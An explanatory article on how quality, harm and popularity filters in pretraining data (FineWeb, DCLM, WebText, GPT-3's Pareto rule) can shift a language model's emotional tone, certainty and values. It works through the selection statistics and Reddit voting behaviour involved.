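# How popularity and quality filters in pretraining data shape a language model's tone and values

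## How web text is filtered before a model learns from it

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. It learns to do this from text that people wrote, most of it from the public web. Developers discard most of the web text they collect. They remove spam, duplicates and pages in other languages, and in many pipelines they then score the remaining text for quality and keep the highest-scoring part. They choose the score to make the model better at tasks such as answering questions. But a score that favours textbooks over diaries may also change how much feeling the training text expresses, how sure it sounds and which moral and political positions it takes, and the model may inherit these changes.

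Language models are trained in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and longest, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens before it, p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. This produces a *base model*, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant through further training on instructions with good answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for correct results. Many developers now add a shorter "midtraining" stage between the two, using a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text.

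Pretraining usually takes most of the computing time. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Italian model took some 250,000 processor hours, with about 235,000 for pretraining and about 4,000 for post-training. Pretraining also uses far more text than midtraining. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining. Post-training can also require a lot of computing, however. The company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens and then, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 chips.

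### One page through the pipeline

Suppose someone writes a blog post about a flood, and Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored snapshots of websites since 2007, copies the page. The archive's raw file includes the menus, adverts and cookie notice around the post, so an extraction program has to pull out the main text. Common Crawl also offers a plain-text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that it contained too much menu text and that models trained on it did worse. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found the same in *DataComp-LM*, a project that compares training sets under fixed conditions.

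The pipeline then checks the page's address against a blocklist of adult or spam sites, and a small classifier estimates how likely the text is to be English. FineWeb keeps pages that score 0.65 or higher. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that the English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens in a sample of Common Crawl.

The next rules concern the shape of the text. FineWeb drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if 10% or more of its characters sit in duplicated lines, or if 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. These rules might remove a poem about the same flood even though they keep a post written in ordinary paragraphs. Penedo and colleagues chose them by *filtering ablation*, which means training matched models on differently filtered data and comparing their benchmark scores. Changes to such rules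 can greatly affect how much text remains. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *CuraWeb* that the customary thresholds would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion documents. They kept 34.2 billion after removing five rules, loosening three and letting mathematics, science and code skip the stage.

If a local news site has copied the flood post, deduplication should leave only one version. FineWeb's pipeline breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences, compares compressed fingerprints of them, and treats documents that are at least 75% similar as copies. This reduced the dataset from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. Deduplication also affects what kind of text remains. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their snapshots at once, the text that survived from an old snapshot was worse than the text they had removed, with more adverts and lists of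 keywords. Text with many copies tends to be better, as Ettinger and colleagues note, but deduplication discards the information about how many copies there were.

Some pipelines also check for toxicity. The original version of C4, a widely used dataset, left out every page that contained any term from a list of "bad words", so a single curse at the council would have excluded the post.

Developers then score the remaining pages for quality and use the scores to decide which pages to include and, in some cases, how often to repeat them. The simplest method is a threshold, and the DataComp-LM project used one to keep the top 10% of documents at this step for its dataset, DCLM-Baseline. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI instead sampled pages for GPT-3 according to their scores. Olmo 3's developers sorted web pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20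 tiers by score, and repeated the best tiers. In their example, the bottom 40% of pages is removed and the top 5% appears seven times.

In the last step, developers mix the surviving web pages with text from other sources. Olmo 3's pretraining tokens were 76% web text, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code, and most of the rest came from mathematics and encyclopedias. The order of the steps varies between pipelines (FineWeb applies some of its rules after deduplication), and few developers use every step.

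### Four kinds of score

A *popularity signal* comes from people voting on, linking to or sharing a page. OpenAI built WebText, GPT-2's training set, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of votes.

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})), so a perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The CCNet pipeline scores pages with a small language model trained on Wikipedia text and favours those with low perplexity.

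Some filters judge web pages by their *likeness to a reference corpus*, a body of text chosen to represent high quality, such as Wikipedia or books. Developers train a quality classifier to tell this text from ordinary web pages, then score every page by how much it resembles the reference. Popularity can also influence this filter, since the reference text for DCLM-Baseline includes high-scoring posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five.

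The newest kind of score is a grade from a language model. A large model grades a sample of pages for some quality, and a small model, which takes less compute to run, learns to imitate those grades and scores the rest. FineWeb-Edu uses grades for educational value. CuraWeb has nine such grades, including writing, coherence, helpfulness and safety.

Li, Fang and colleagues compared all four kinds of score on the same pool of text. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters and averaged their results over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Without any of these scores, the result was 27.5. Selecting pages by their links lowered it to 26.1, while a language model's judgement gave 28.6, perplexity 29.0 and the best classifier 30.2. In this field, text is considered high quality if models that learn from it do well on tests. Li, Fang and colleagues also found human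 judgements of quality to be of limited use for picking training text. They did not measure tone or values, and they list fairness and safety among the things their tests left out.

### Quality filters and harm filters

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes a quality filter as positively defined, meaning that it specifies which text to keep and discards the rest. Harm filters work the opposite way, removing text specified as offensive or dangerous and keeping the rest. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) distinguishes three methods of harm filtering: lists of web addresses, lists of words, and classifiers.

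Longpre and colleagues trained a series of models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that quality and toxicity filters had opposite effects. Quality filtering improved performance on the tasks they tested but made the models produce more toxic text, while toxicity filtering reduced toxic output but hurt performance. This may be partly because highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than documents with little toxicity. Books were the most toxic source, but their text was also high quality.

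The amounts differ too. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of known people each one removed. Word lists and toxicity classifiers removed between 0.1% and about 4%, and two quality filters between 11% and 45%. This fits the observation in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) that most developers use simple harm filters that take out little. Quality filters are therefore the likelier place to look for a large effect on the general run of text. (The border is not perfectly clean: CuraWeb drops a page that fails on writing, coherence, completeness or safety, all in one step.)

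Removing harmful text may not improve the finished model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues found that more toxic pretraining data made a base model more toxic but also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards.

### How much the filters remove

The *retention rate* is the share of documents or tokens that a filter keeps. It depends heavily on the stage of filtering from which it is measured. FineWeb-Edu holds 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so filtering by grade removed about 91% of a dataset that earlier steps had already much reduced. GneissWeb, which Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) built from the same 15 trillion tokens with a looser combination of filters, keeps about two thirds.

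| Dataset | Starting point | What is left | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 240 trillion tokens of raw crawl | 3.8 trillion | 1.6% |
| Olmo 3, web part | 252.6 billion raw documents | 3.15 billion in the training mix | 1.2% |
| CuraWeb | 184.9 billion raw documents | 6.4 billion before final sampling | 3.5% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb | 1.3 trillion | 9% |
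| GneissWeb | 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb | 10 trillion | 67% |

Overall survival rates of 1% or 2% overstate how selective the quality scores are, because earlier steps remove most of the documents. In CuraWeb, removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. In the DCLM-Baseline pipeline, 19.9% of the original documents remained after the language filter and rules, 13.7% after deduplication and 1.4% after the quality classifier, so the classifier kept about one in ten of the documents that reached it. That is still severe selection, and it is more relevant to tone and values than the overall rate because it describes a choice between different pages of readable English.

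Heavy filtering is still normal, and Li, Zhou and colleagues describe datasets such as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM as the core of pretraining data. But this may change. Mohri and colleagues trained models on small samples of Common Crawl, filtered and unfiltered, and found that the unfiltered text gave the best results when the model was large enough and trained for enough steps. By their extrapolation, the whole 240-trillion-token pool might give better results than its filtered versions once training uses about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with the 5.7 × 10^22 used to train EngGPT2.

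### Feeling, certainty and values

Three traits of a text could change under this selection. *Emotional register* is how much feeling a text expresses, and which feelings. *Expressed certainty* is how sure it sounds, as shown by hedges ("perhaps") and boosters ("clearly"); whether the writer is right is a separate matter. *Value content* is the moral and political positions that a text takes and, more broadly, the people whose outlook it carries. The flood post can show each one changing while the other two stay roughly where they were:

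| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | The river flooded eleven houses in January. The new car park upstream probably made it worse. |
| More feeling | The river flooded eleven houses in January, and I still feel sick when it rains. The new car park upstream probably made it worse. |
| More certainty | The river flooded eleven houses in January. The new car park upstream clearly made it worse. |
| A value position | The river flooded eleven houses in January. The new car park upstream probably made it worse, and a council should put homes before parking. |

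Real web pages seldom differ in only one trait. An angry post about a local council is likely to sound certain too, so a filter that removed anger would probably also remove some certainty and some political content.

The case that filters shape a model's tone and values needs four premises:

1. Filters select on a score. Whether a page enters the training mix, and sometimes how often, depends on a number.
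2. The score goes together with tone and values. Pages with high scores differ from pages with low scores in feeling, certainty or moral and political position.
3. Models reproduce the text that developers give them. A base model that learns from calmer, surer or differently opinionated text writes text that leans the same way.
4. Later training does not erase the result. Some of the difference is still there after post-training.

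If all four premises hold, a developer who picks a filter for its benchmark scores also partly determines how the assistant will sound and what it will favour, perhaps without knowing it. Researchers can test the premise about scores and tone by comparing the pages a filter keeps with those it drops. Testing the two premises about models requires filtering ablations, which take far more compute, and measurements of tone and values that benchmark scores do not provide.

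## What selecting by a score does to the traits that go with it

A filter changes the tone of a body of text whenever calm and emotional pages have different chances of passing it. The size of the change follows from a short piece of algebra that works for any score and any trait. (Evolutionary biologists know it as the core of the Price equation, which gives the change in a characteristic between generations when some of its bearers leave more offspring.)

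Let p(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the pool before filtering, and s(x) the probability that the filter keeps it. The kept text then has the distribution

q(x) = p(x) s(x) / E[s],

where E[s], the average of s over the pool, is the retention rate. Now let T(x) be any trait with a number attached, such as emotional words per hundred. Its mean in the kept text is E[T s] / E[s]. Subtracting the old mean, E[T], gives

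shift in the mean of T = (E[T s] − E[T] E[s]) / E[s] = Cov(T, s) / E[s].

The covariance is negative when pages with more of the trait have a worse chance of passing, and the mean then falls.

Suppose one page in ten is angry, and a filter keeps 10% of the calm pages and 5% of the angry ones. It keeps 9.5% of all pages, and the angry share drops from 10% to 5.3%. If the filter kept 1% and 0.5% instead, the angry share would still drop to 5.3%, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. A developer could therefore discard 99% of the web without changing its tone, as long as the filter kept pages of every tone at the same rate.

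The identity holds regardless of why the score and the trait go together. It also covers mixes that repeat pages, such as Olmo 3's, if s(x) is the expected number of copies of a page instead of a probability. When a pipeline applies several filters in a row, their shifts add up, provided each filter's covariance is computed over the pages that reached it.

### Hard thresholds and the tails

With a hard threshold, s(x) is 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it. To get numbers out of the identity, assume that the score and the trait follow a joint normal distribution (two bell curves with a correlation ρ between them), and measure both in standard deviations (SD) from their means. If a fraction k of pages lies above the cutoff c, the mean score of those pages is

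λ = φ(c) / k,

where φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. A page one SD higher in score is on average ρ SD higher in the trait, so the mean of the trait moves by ρλ.

If a filter keeps the top 8% of pages, the cutoff is 1.41 SD above the mean score, and the kept pages average about 1.86 SD above it (λ). If the correlation between score and emotional intensity is −0.3 (an illustrative value), mean intensity falls by 0.56 SD. The average kept page is then less emotionally intense than about 71% of the original pool.

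The extremes change much more than the average does:

| Emotional intensity | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | Remaining fraction of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the old mean | 50% | 28% | over half |
| More than 1 SD above | 15.9% | 5.3% | a third |
| More than 2 SD above | 2.3% | 0.4% | a sixth |
| More than 3 SD above | 0.135% | 0.01% | a thirteenth |

A bell curve falls off more and more steeply away from its centre, so a small shift causes a large relative change in the tails. At the low end, pages more than 2 SD below the original mean grow from 2.3% of the text to 6.7%. A researcher who compared only average sentiment before and after filtering would find a moderate change and could miss that grief, rage and elation had nearly disappeared.

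Stricter filtering increases the shift less than one might expect. With ρ still at −0.3, keeping the top two thirds of pages moves the mean by 0.16 SD, the top 10% by 0.53 and the top 1% by 0.80. Going from 10% to 1% keeps a tenth as much text but increases the shift by only about half. Doubling the correlation doubles the shift. Measuring the correlation well is therefore more useful for predicting a filter's effect on tone than knowing the exact retention rate.

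Real traits are unlikely to be normally distributed. Most web pages probably express little feeling, and a few express a great deal. The covariance identity still holds for such traits, but the figures based on λ do not. A score could also penalise only rants and otherwise be unaffected by feeling. Selecting by that score would remove the upper tail and barely change the mean.

### Selection can link unrelated traits

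Selection also creates correlations between previously unrelated traits. Suppose experts wrote 30% of pages, 30% of pages are warm in tone, and the two traits are independent. A filter that keeps any page with at least one of these traits keeps 51% of pages, and experts wrote 59% of those. Experts wrote only 30% of the warm pages it keeps, but all of the others, because a page that isn't warm passes only if an expert wrote it. The correlation between expertise and warmth was zero in the pool and is −0.70 in the kept text. A model trained on this text would learn to treat warmth as a sign that the writer is not an expert.

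This is called collider bias because, in a diagram of causes, the arrows from expertise and warmth meet, or collide, at "kept". Looking only at kept pages produces an association between the two.

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for an effect of this kind in BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that fill in missing words. About as many girls as boys were born in 1801, but few of those girls later had access to the resources and recognition that lead to a Wikipedia biography. Birth year and gender both affect who gets a page, so the two are correlated among people who have one. McMilin gave the models sentences such as "[MASK] was a teenager, in 1953", using 60 variants for each year from 1801 to 2001, and recorded the probabilities of male and female pronouns. The probabilities varied with the year, and with the country when McMilin used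 places instead of dates. Larger models showed no clear improvement. Both models learned from text that had already gone through selection, so the result is stronger evidence for the association than for its cause. The selection also came from history and Wikipedia's editors rather than from a developer's score.

Economists have found the same problem in survey data. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives the example of a job training study in which people with higher incomes report their earnings more often. Training and luck both raise income, so the untrained people who report are luckier than untrained people in general. This makes the training look less useful than it is, and surveying more people does not correct the bias.

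James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979) treats this as a missing variable problem. Suppose earnings equal βx + u, where x is training and u is everything else, and a person enters the data only when a second quantity, whose correlation with u is ρ, exceeds a cutoff. Among the people in the data, the mean of u is then ρσλ instead of zero, where σ is the standard deviation of u and λ is the same inverse Mills ratio as above, now calculated for each person from their chance of being in the data. A regression that omits λ attributes part of λ's effect to training. Heckman corrects for this by first estimating everyone's chance of entering the data, then adding the resulting λ to the regression as a variable.

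The correction relies on a linear model and normal errors, and it requires some information about the people who are missing. Developers of language models can get this kind of information more easily, because they can keep the pages they discard and the pages' scores. But ordinary pretraining makes no correction.

### From kept pages to next-token predictions

A language model learns the probability of each continuation given a context, and a filter can change the mix of pages without changing these conditional probabilities. Write c for the context, y for a continuation, and s(c, y) for the average chance that the filter keeps a page on which y follows c. In the kept text,

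q(y | c) = p(y | c) s(c, y) / Σ p(y′ | c) s(c, y′),

where the sum runs over all possible continuations y′. If the chance of keeping the page depends only on the context, s is the same in every term and cancels. A filter that dropped half of all pages about floods, whatever they said, would leave an ideal model's predictions about flood pages untouched, provided the context already showed that the page was about a flood. The model would meet such pages less often and would continue them in the same way.

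If a filter's chance of keeping a page depends on how the page continues, the model's predictions change. Suppose that after a certain opening, half the pages continue with facts and half with distress, and that the filter keeps 30% of the factual pages and 10% of the distressed ones. Out of every 100 such pages, 15 factual and 5 distressed ones remain, so a model that fits the kept text perfectly will write the distressed version 25% of the time, half as often as people did. The filter has tripled the odds of a factual continuation. An opening that led to distress nine times in ten before filtering would still do so three times in four afterward.

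Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this condition is exact for statistical data in general. The original conditional probabilities can be recovered from selected data alone if and only if selection is independent of the outcome once the inputs are known. To show that the condition is necessary, they construct two worlds that produce identical kept data. In the example above, people in one world write both continuations equally often and the filter prefers facts, while people in the other write facts 75% of the time and the filter is neutral. Because the kept pages look the same in both worlds, neither more text nor a better algorithm can tell them apart.

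When selection depends only on the outcome, comparisons between contexts remain correct as odds ratios. If distress is more likely after a sentence about a funeral than after one about a car park, the kept text still shows the difference, though distress is less common after both.

Mohri and colleagues derive a matching formula for a simplified model whose predictions are a weighted vote among similar training examples. If there is one right answer and the model is not yet certain of it, filtering improves the prediction exactly when the filter passes wrong answers at a lower rate than right ones. This is a good reason to filter pages about facts, such as the names of capital cities. Tone has no right answer, so the ratio of pass rates only determines which tone the model becomes more likely to produce.

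Quality filters nearly always score the whole page, after its writer has finished it, so the score depends on what follows almost any given context. The effect on each single token is usually tiny. Let h be the average chance of being kept among pages that begin in a given way. Then

q(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) = p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) × h(x_1, …, x_t) / h(x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

The filter multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of h, the page's expected score, after that token to h before it. Multiplying these ratios across a whole page cancels the intermediate values of h and leaves s(x) / E[s]. If the filter makes a 500-token page three times as common, the average token becomes only 0.2% more likely.

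These small changes are larger where the tone of a page is still open. A page that is ten paragraphs into a furious diary is unlikely to pass the filter whichever word comes next, so the ratio is close to 1 and an ideal model continues the diary much as it would have without the filter. An experiment by Mohri and colleagues gives indirect support for this, although it did not test tone. They added documents with scrambled word order to the training text, and a 330-million-parameter model became better at predicting normal text overall. The advantage disappeared on the first token of a document, because an empty context contains no sign of whether the document is scrambled. If tone works the same way, filtering should affect a base model's writing most after a short or neutral prompt and least after a long prompt with a strong voice.

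### Where real models depart from the ideal

Here, an ideal model is one that can represent the true probabilities and learns from unlimited text until it does. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves for a large class of such problems that ordinary training remains optimal when only the mix of inputs changes. This no longer holds when no setting of the model's parameters gives the true probabilities. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that training then finds the parameters that fit the training mix best overall, which can be far from the best ones for a different mix.

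In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) compared simple classifiers on a standard dataset of personal records. People under 30 were made nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. This bias did less harm to logistic regression, which models the conditional probability directly, as the training set grew. Naive Bayes, which wrongly assumes that a person's characteristics are independent, got worse as the biased training set grew. Language models also model the conditional probability directly, which is some reason to expect them to be robust to this kind of bias.

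But the guarantee holds only with unlimited data, and only if every kind of input has some chance of being selected. With a finite amount of text, Zadrozny points out, estimates are noisier where the filter leaves few examples. Where it leaves none, the model has to extrapolate.

Limited capacity is another problem. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes an optimal learner that divides a fixed capacity between two kinds of text according to how much each additional unit would reduce the overall error. If one kind falls below a certain share of the mix, the learner gives it no capacity. The theory is about memorising facts, but it could also apply to a rare style of writing. A filter that makes grief memoirs ten times rarer might push them below the share at which a small model learns them well. By contrast, Mohri and colleagues show that in a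 linear model with enough capacity for all its tasks, tasks with clearly different inputs stop interfering with one another. They suspect that large language models are likewise very robust to changes in the mix of inputs but vulnerable to changes in what follows a given input.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that if training were perfect, a model would learn to predict messy text best from messy text. So if a model trained on clean text predicts messy text better than one trained on messy text, clean text must be easier to learn from. They found this advantage when they mixed clean and deliberately dirty documents in different proportions, but not when quality classifiers chose the text. They suggest that these classifiers pick up something closer to style or subject area.

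All of these departures from the ideal case let a filter affect predictions even when it selects on context alone, which gives it more influence over tone. They should matter most for small models and rare kinds of text. But a larger model will more faithfully reproduce changes that come from selecting on the continuation.

### Soft thresholds

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 gave low-scoring pages a small chance. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the pipeline drew a random number for each document from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small numbers and occasionally a large one, and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 minus its score. The version of the distribution in OpenAI's code exceeds a value v with probability (1 + v)^(−α), so

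s(x) = (2 − score)^(−α).

OpenAI set α to 9. A document with a perfect score of 1 was always kept, one with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, one with 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one with 0 had a 0.2% chance. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also some that were unlike the reference text. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used the same rule with α = 3, which raises the chance for a document with a score of 0 to 12.5%. Its developers chose that value to get the amount of text they needed. With their classifier, the rule kept 24% of documents at α = 3. It would have kept 59% at α = 1 and 6% at α = 9.

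For a given retention rate, a hard threshold moves the mean score as far as any rule can. A soft rule moves it less, and it especially protects the tails of correlated traits. In the earlier example, the filter keeps 8% of pages, and score has a correlation of −0.3 with emotional intensity. If the developer fills a quarter of the places with random pages from below the cutoff and the rest with the top 6%, mean emotional intensity falls by 0.44 SD, only modestly less than the original 0.56. But pages more than 2 SD above the old mean intensity make up about 0.9% of the text instead of 0.4%.

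A soft rule also makes the selection reversible in principle. Zadrozny shows that weighting each kept example by the inverse of its chance of selection recovers the original distribution, as long as every example had some chance of being kept. A hard threshold fails this condition because it removes every page below the cutoff. Under GPT-3's rule, which uses α = 9, a page with a score of 0 would need 512 times the weight of a page with a score of 1. A few odd pages would have enormous influence on training, so the correction is hardly practical, but at α = 3 the largest weight is only 8.

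### Separate thresholds for each register

A *register* is a kind of text defined by its situation of use, such as news, instructions or forum discussion. If a filter drops feeling mainly because it drops forums, an obvious remedy is to rank news against news and forum posts against forum posts, and to keep the same percentage of each. How much this achieves depends on how the covariance divides. For registers R,

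Cov(T, s) = Cov(E[T | R], E[s | R]) + E[Cov(T, s | R)].

The between-register part, Cov(E[T | R], E[s | R]), is negative when the more emotional registers have lower retention rates. The within-register part, E[Cov(T, s | R)], is negative when the filter tends to keep the calmer pages of each register. If all registers have the same retention rate, E[s | R] is constant, so the between-register part is zero and only the within-register part remains.

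Suppose a hypothetical pool is half news and half forum posts, and the forum posts are on average one standard deviation more emotional. A single score threshold keeps 15% of the news and 1% of the forum posts. Within each type of document, the correlation between score and how emotional the text is equals −0.15.

| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| News kept | 15% | 8% |
| Forum posts kept | 1% | 8% |
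| Shift between registers | −0.44 SD | 0 |
| Shift within registers | −0.24 SD | −0.28 SD |
| Total shift in feeling | −0.68 SD | −0.28 SD |

Separate thresholds remove more than half of the shift in this example. The part of the shift that occurs within registers grows slightly, because the filter must be stricter with news, which makes up most of what the single threshold kept. The resulting training data would include plenty of forum posts, but they would be the calmer ones.

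Olmo 3's developers took a similar approach, ranking pages within topics, but this can still favor one register over another. The topic of health, for example, includes both medical leaflets and patients' diaries.

### Gao's experiment on aggressive filtering

The same arithmetic applies to quality itself, since a filter selects on a score that is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, was an early test of whether a filter can be too strict. Gao scored Common Crawl documents with a simple classifier trained to recognise text like WebText, then applied the Pareto rule at six settings that discarded between 41% and 93% of them. At each setting, Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of the kept text, so the amount of text was the same for every model and only the selection differed. As the filter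 became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks first rose and then fell. On almost every task, a less heavily filtered model did best. GPT-3's filter had been stricter still, discarding about 98.7%.

Gao attributed the fall in accuracy to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. Gao meant the "regressional" version, in which a score is partly quality and partly noise, so selecting for very high scores also selects for noise. This effect alone cannot explain the fall. In the normal model above, if the score has any positive correlation with quality, the average quality of the kept pages rises by ρλ and keeps rising as the filter tightens, though more slowly than the average score. For accuracy to fall, the relation between score and usefulness has to bend at high scores, or the kept text has to lose something the tasks need.

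Gao's other experiment supports the explanation that strict filtering removes text the model needs. A second classifier estimated the share of kept documents that resembled books. That share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Performance on LAMBADA, a test built from passages of novels, fell at a somewhat stricter setting. Text resembling medical abstracts also became rarer as the filter tightened, shortly before the main drop in performance on a medical test.

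In later work, strict filtering did not always backfire. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, even filtering beyond the best setting was better on average than not filtering, though quality filtering hurt performance on questions about books, which fits Gao's result. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on text selected using several reference corpora. Accuracy on a science test generally kept improving as they kept less text. It dipped only when the reference corpus was mathematical web pages, probably because the selected text became too specialised. Gao did not expect the exact thresholds to carry over to other classifiers.

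Gao did not measure tone, but the results for book-like text show how a trait can respond to a real filter. The share of such text hardly changed under mild filtering and then fell steeply, whereas with normal distributions and a fixed correlation it would have started to change as soon as the filter discarded any text. Testing only a lenient filter would therefore not have revealed the effect of a strict one.

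## Popularity: what upvotes, links and shares select

How much a filter shifts tone depends largely on how closely its score correlates with the tone of the pages, which varies by type of score. Developers have used popularity signals as a cheap substitute for human judgements of quality, but a page can be popular for reasons other than quality.

Suppose someone posts the account of the flood on Reddit, a site whose members submit links or text to topic communities called subreddits and vote each submission up or down. Some readers may upvote it because it is accurate and well written (quality). Others may do so because they too blame the council (agreement), or because the headline caught their eye (attention). And the post will collect more votes in a subreddit with a million members than in one with two hundred (reach). If V people see the post, a fraction u of them vote it up and a fraction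 d vote it down, its expected score is

1 + V(u − d).

The 1 is included because Reddit counts the poster as the first upvoter. V is reach, while quality, agreement and attention all affect u and d. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell how much each of these four factors contributed.

### WebText and its replicas

The best-known dataset built on votes is WebText, which Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) created to train GPT-2 and described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They had found many unintelligible documents in Common Crawl, and checking a whole web crawl by hand would have been far too expensive, so they used pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma. They took that score as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny", which is a looser standard than quality.

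This gave them 45 million links to pages outside Reddit. After extracting the text, removing duplicates and cleaning up, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it, and the overlap would have made GPT-2's results harder to interpret. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a study of toxic text in language models and their training data, reports that they also used a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits.

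OpenAI never released WebText, so other people rebuilt it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made OpenWebText using the same rule and dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, extended the collection to more years in *OpenWebText2*, whose documentation describes how all three datasets were made.

| Dataset | Reddit posts up to | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| WebText | December 2017 | about 8 million |
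| OpenWebText | December 2017 | 8.0 million |
| OpenWebText2 | April 2020 | 17.1 million |

The replicas differ more than their shared rule suggests. When Gehman and colleagues searched WebText and OpenWebText for matching documents, they found an overlap of only about 29%, or at least 2.3 million documents. Dates, dead links and cleaning rules evidently matter a good deal. OpenWebText2 also applies the cutoff to a "combined" score. If that means the sum over all posts linking to a page, a page could meet the cutoff with three posts that had only their submitters' own votes.

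### Getting posted, then getting votes

To reach 3 karma, a post needs two more upvotes than downvotes from people other than its author. That sounds easy, yet many posts fail. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, followed 93,019 posts from late 2013 and early 2014 and found that at least half ended with a score of 2 or lower. (Their sample took in every kind of post, including pictures and plain text, so the figure for links may differ.)

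A page that nobody posts cannot be selected, and this excludes far more of the web than the vote does. Common Crawl's database of known addresses held about 25 billion entries in August 2023, according to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla report on the archive (Baack, 2024). Even if only one posted link in three had reached 3 karma, the 45 million links in WebText would imply about 135 million posted links, or about half a percent of those addresses.

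Under the normal model in the previous section, keeping the top 0.5% of pages shifts a trait's average by 2.9ρ standard deviations, while keeping the top half shifts it by 0.8ρ. These figures are only a rough guide, because posting is not a threshold on a single score, but they suggest that what Reddit's members choose to post could affect the tone of WebText more than how they vote. Gehman and colleagues note that those members skew male, so they are not a cross-section of the public. A researcher could separate the effects of posting and voting by comparing ordinary web pages with all pages linked on Reddit, and then comparing the linked pages above and below 3 karma.

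### Many voters have not opened the page

Reddit users can vote on a post from a ranked list of titles without opening it. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) used a browser extension to record a year of page loads, clicks and votes from 309 Reddit users who volunteered to install it. The volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, and for 30,421 of them (73%), they had opened neither the content nor the comments before voting.

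Almost a third of participants who voted looked at the content or comments less than 20% of the time, while about 17% did so at least 80% of the time. The participants were volunteers and may not be typical. The extension recorded only activity on Reddit, so someone who had already read an article on a newspaper's site would count as not having opened it. Still, such reading would have to be very common to reduce 73% to a small minority. Sharing on other platforms may be no more careful. Glenski and colleagues cite a finding that people share 59% of a common type of shortened link on Twitter without ever reading the page.

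People often vote on a title that differs from the publisher's. In *The Impact of Crowds on News Engagement*, Horne and Adalı (2017) collected about 72,700 news articles posted in 2012 and 2013 to r/worldnews, a large subreddit for international news, along with the titles posters gave them. Posters had changed at least one word in 85% of titles in 2012 and just over 70% in 2013. When they kept almost nothing of the original title, the new one was longer, more informal, more positive and less negative.

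Posts with altered titles scored slightly higher. In a random pair of posts, one from the top tenth by score and one from the bottom half, the higher-scoring post has the more heavily altered title 54% or 55% of the time, depending on the year. This may be partly because people who rewrite titles also choose better stories. WebText contains the linked page but not the Reddit title, so a cheerful title can attract the votes that bring a gloomy article into the training data.

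### Luck and early votes

A cutoff at 3 karma leaves much to chance. Ignore downvotes and suppose that upvotes arrive independently. A post then needs at least two of them, which happens with probability

1 − e^(−uV)(1 + uV).

If each viewer has a 2% chance of upvoting a page, the page has a 26% chance of reaching 3 karma with 50 viewers and a 91% chance with 200. A less appealing page, which each viewer has only a 1% chance of upvoting, has a 59% chance with 200 viewers, which is higher than the more appealing page's chance with 50.

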